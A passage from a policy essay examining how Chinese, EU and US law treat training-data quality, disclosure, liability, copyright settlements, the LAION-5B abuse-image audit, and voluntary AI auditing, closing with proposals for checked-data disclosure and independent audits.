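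China already sets numerical limits on illegal or harmful content in training data. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require companies to use lawful sources and take effective steps to make training data more truthful and accurate. In 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published a document that turned these duties into tests. A company must reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. Reviewers then read at least 4,000 items chosen at random from the whole corpus, and at least 96% must pass. The company must also check at least 10% of the corpus with keyword lists or classifiers, and at least 98% of that sample must pass. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document in November 2025 and keeps the sampling test. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it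 when deciding whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public.

Having people review a sample of 4,000 items at $15 each would cost $60,000 and measure the failure rate well. A corpus that was 5% faulty would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing. But a corpus of a billion documents can pass with 40 million faulty ones, or 4%, in it. An attacker's 250 planted documents would hardly change the pass rate, even if the reviewers recognised every one.

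The bigger limitation is that inaccuracy counts as a failure only for sensitive services, such as medical information and psychological counselling. A web page that gives 3 as the only root of x² = 9 would pass. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups, and inaccuracy appears only in the fifth. The first group consists of political and other content that violates "core socialist values", and the next three cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and violations of people's rights.

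China's rules are stricter for labels. Reviewers must sample every batch of labels that teach a model to do its tasks, and the company must redo any labels found to be inaccurate. At least one reviewer must approve each label used to teach safe behaviour. This is the most specific accuracy rule in any law discussed here, and it covers a part of the data where checking each item is affordable. The rules also put pressure on data vendors, because a company may use purchased data only if the seller guarantees its source, quality and safety and supplies supporting evidence.

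### Rules about disclosure

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Developers fill in a template that the Commission published in July 2025. It covers public and private datasets, data from users, model-written data, the websites that supplied the most text, copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. It has no entry for errors, which explains why Anthropic's summary doesn't mention them. Regulators can see more than the public because developers must also keep technical documentation that describes how they detect unsuitable sources.

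California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to disclose information about their training data on 12 topics (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). These include the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether and why the developer cleaned them. A developer can meet the cleaning requirement by reporting that it removed duplicates, without checking whether any of the answers in the data are correct.

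Writing such a summary costs a company much less if it kept good records, so the law probably encourages developers to track where their data comes from. The law sets no minimum company size, and it applies to anyone who substantially modifies a model for public use as well as to the original developer. It sets no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation. For a large lab, the total would depend mostly on how a court counted violations.

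The summaries published so far are broad. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into categories such as public material, partners' data and information from users. An illustrator might learn from a summary which dataset to search for their drawings, but wouldn't find a list of individual works.

Even this much disclosure is in dispute. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that its datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also claims that the law is too vague and violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. California's attorney general replied that the law regulates ordinary commercial speech by requiring facts that help consumers choose between models (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law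 before US appellate court*, 2026).

In March 2026, a district judge refused to block the law while the case continues. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the appeal on November 18 but had not ruled by November 28. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The appeal will not settle the constitutional questions, whichever side wins. Developers must publish their summaries until a court decides otherwise.

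The case matters for any future law that requires developers to publish error rates, because a state would find an error rate harder to defend as simple factual information than a list of sources. An error rate depends on what the auditor counts as an error. For the preference dataset UltraFeedback, two methods gave rates of 6% and 20–30%.

### Who pays when someone is hurt

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes a software company liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if the company was not careless. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal files. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law.

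The Directive removes much of the difficulty of tracing harm to a training item. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends ten times the right dose of a drug because of false pages in its training data. The patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to identify the false pages. Courts can order the company to hand over evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

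A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A small checking budget is no excuse, so this defense is unlikely to cover a wrong dose that any pharmacist would have spotted.

The patient could still lose, because the Directive covers software but not information as such. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice was hurt, but the court ruled under the old directive that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product. Courts will have to decide whether a wrong dose from a chatbot is more like a newspaper's mistake or a fault in a medical device.

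Much of the harm discussed in earlier sections falls outside the Directive. Someone who loses money after following bad financial advice, or whom a flattering chatbot encourages in a false belief, can't claim compensation under it unless the result is an injury it covers. A company that does face liability can choose how to reduce it. Blocking all questions about doses may be cheaper than checking the medical text, so the Directive gives companies a reason to make their products safer but not necessarily to improve their data.

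A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have addressed training data more directly. The Commission proposed it in 2022 for fault-based claims. If a high-risk system's training data didn't meet the quality criteria in Article 10, a court could have presumed, under certain conditions, that the failure caused the system's harmful output. That would have shifted the burden of proof on causation from the victim to a developer that had skipped its checks. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

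### The price of pirated books

Copyright law has so far cost AI developers far more than any rule about accuracy. In 2024 a group of authors sued Anthropic, which had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books could be lawful "fair use", but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of the roughly 480,000 books that qualified. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

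Spread over seven million files, the settlement comes to about $214 per file. By the earlier break-even rule, a lab in that position should be willing to spend up to that much per file to ensure its copy is lawful. It should spend nothing extra to check whether the book is accurate, because every qualifying book brought the same payment. An algebra textbook whose answers omit −3 would bring its author as much as one with a complete key.

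Anthropic also bought printed books and scanned them, which Alsup found lawful. The same text, with the same mistakes, could therefore cost the company $3,000 if it downloaded the book from a pirate site, or the price of a used copy if it bought the book. The $3,000 is less than the $5,000 per title that Microsoft paid to license some HarperCollins books, although a licence gives a continuing right to use the text and the settlement covers only past conduct.

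The settlement is better evidence of what bad provenance can cost a company than of the value of checking provenance. According to Alsup's ruling, Anthropic's staff knew that the libraries were pirated, so they would have learned nothing new from a check. Other companies may now keep better records, partly because plaintiffs can demand to see them. In another copyright case, Meta named only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge found this number "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

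Records can also hurt the company that keeps them. US law normally limits statutory damages to $30,000 per work but allows up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If an internal audit found pirated books and the company did nothing, the audit would help to prove wilfulness. A cautious lawyer might advise a lab to delete the books at once, or not to commission the audit.

### When checking is a crime

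The law can discourage checking even when everyone wants the faulty items removed, as an audit of images shows. In 2022 the German non-profit LAION released LAION-5B, a list of links to nearly six billion images on the web, with captions. Developers used it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION distributed only the links, so anyone training on the dataset had to download the images.

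In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched LAION-5B for images of child sexual abuse. US law makes it a crime to possess such images knowingly, with no general exception for researchers, so he couldn't download a sample and look at it. LAION's software had scored each image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and Thiel sent the links with the highest scores to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose analysts may lawfully view the material, helped verify the results.

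Thiel found 3,226 suspected images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. These are minimum figures, because fingerprints identify only images that someone has already reported and many links no longer worked. LAION withdrew the dataset and released a new version in August 2024, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations.

The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million links. A random sample of 4,000, the number in China's standard, would have had about a 0.2% chance of including one. Only a targeted search could find them, and the law permits very few people to confirm the results. Public money and donations paid for much of that work, and the developers who had trained on the images paid for none of it.

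US law also gives developers a reason not to search their training data for child sexual abuse images. Possessing such images is a crime only if the developer knows it has them, so one that has never searched is in a safer legal position than one that has found images and kept them while deciding what to do. One defence covers people who promptly destroy or report what they find, but only if they had fewer than three images.

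A newer EU rule concerns what models produce. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate images of child sexual abuse, or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The ban gives developers a stronger reason to clean their training images, but they may also be able to comply by filtering prompts and outputs, without searching the data.

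### Auditors chosen by the companies

The United States has no federal law that requires developers to check training data for errors. It does have an agreement that President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results.

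None of these layers mentions training data. An auditor might examine it if a company counted checking its RL tasks among its alignment controls, but the company could just as well rely on tests of the finished model. The auditor would then check whether the company runs those tests properly, without seeing the answer keys for its RL tasks.

Each company later agreed to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments remain voluntary, although Trump called the accord morally binding.

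Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what makes one independent. A firm could help design a company's controls and then report favourably on them, or agree to leave the main risks out of its review. The problem is real, although Desai's company sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can perform them.

An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the choice of auditor matters. Factories there used to hire and pay their own auditors. In a study published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state regulator to test a different system. The regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely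 to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories reduced their pollution. Judging training data is harder than measuring smoke, and honest auditors can disagree about it. Independence therefore matters more for AI, because a vague standard gives a friendly auditor more room to be lenient.

### Should the law require more?

The main argument for a stronger duty is that some of the cost falls on third parties, who can rarely recover it by suing because they don't know what a model trained on.

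The earlier example based on Catalini and colleagues' model illustrates what easier proof might achieve. If a presumption like the one in the withdrawn directive raised the share of the harm that a company pays for from 4% to 25%, the company would spend $3 million more on verification, and the remaining harm would fall by $30 million. The benefit is large because the company initially pays for so little of the harm. However, the numbers are invented, and a presumption would also make some companies pay for harm that their data didn't cause.

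Cost is the usual argument for restraint. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, attributes to the Commission an estimate that compliance will cost €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. This covers all the Act's requirements, so checking data can account for only part of it. The higher figure is about 10% of a year's revenue for a product with €400,000 in annual sales, but 0.1% for one with €40 million. Checking data is especially likely to weigh more heavily on small companies because the sample needed for a given level of confidence doesn't shrink with the size of the company. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Digital Omnibus only delayed those demands and left them largely unchanged.

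A deeper objection is that regulators don't know what to measure. A law that set a maximum error rate for web text would make developers pay for something with little proven effect on behaviour, while one loophole in an RL task could do more damage than thousands of inaccurate pages. Companies would also work toward whatever number the law set. Under China's sampling test, removing banned content from ordinary web text raises a company's pass rate, but correcting the text's arithmetic would not.

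This objection is strong against a single standard for all data, but much weaker against a duty to report what a company has checked. A disclosure law could require a company to report, for each major dataset, how many items it examined, who or what examined them, what counted as a fault and how many faults it found. A developer that had checked nothing would have to report zero. Having experts work out the answers to 300 items costs about $13,500, which most companies that train models for the public could afford for their most important datasets. Small firms that only adapt an existing model could report on the data they added.

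Such reports would be of little use if companies could choose easy samples or friendly reviewers. A regulator could have independent auditors, assigned at random as in Gujarat, repeat a few of the checks each year. Confidentiality rules would let the auditors see RL tasks that a lab wants to keep secret, which partly addresses xAI's complaint about trade secrets. The law would also have to ensure that a lab that finds abuse images or pirated books and promptly reports or removes them is no worse off than one that never searched. For abuse images, this protection would need to be limited to approved auditors working under strict controls.

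Public datasets and benchmarks need a different solution, because no company is responsible for fixing them. A government could pay for audits from general taxes or from a levy on the largest buyers of data. If labs spend $10 billion a year on data, a 1% levy would raise $100 million. Scale AI's review would have cost $182 per task. At that price, the levy would pay for about 550,000 task reviews a year, hundreds of times the number needed to re-examine SWE-bench Pro. The companies that use the tests most would pay the levy, and small developers would get the corrected versions free.
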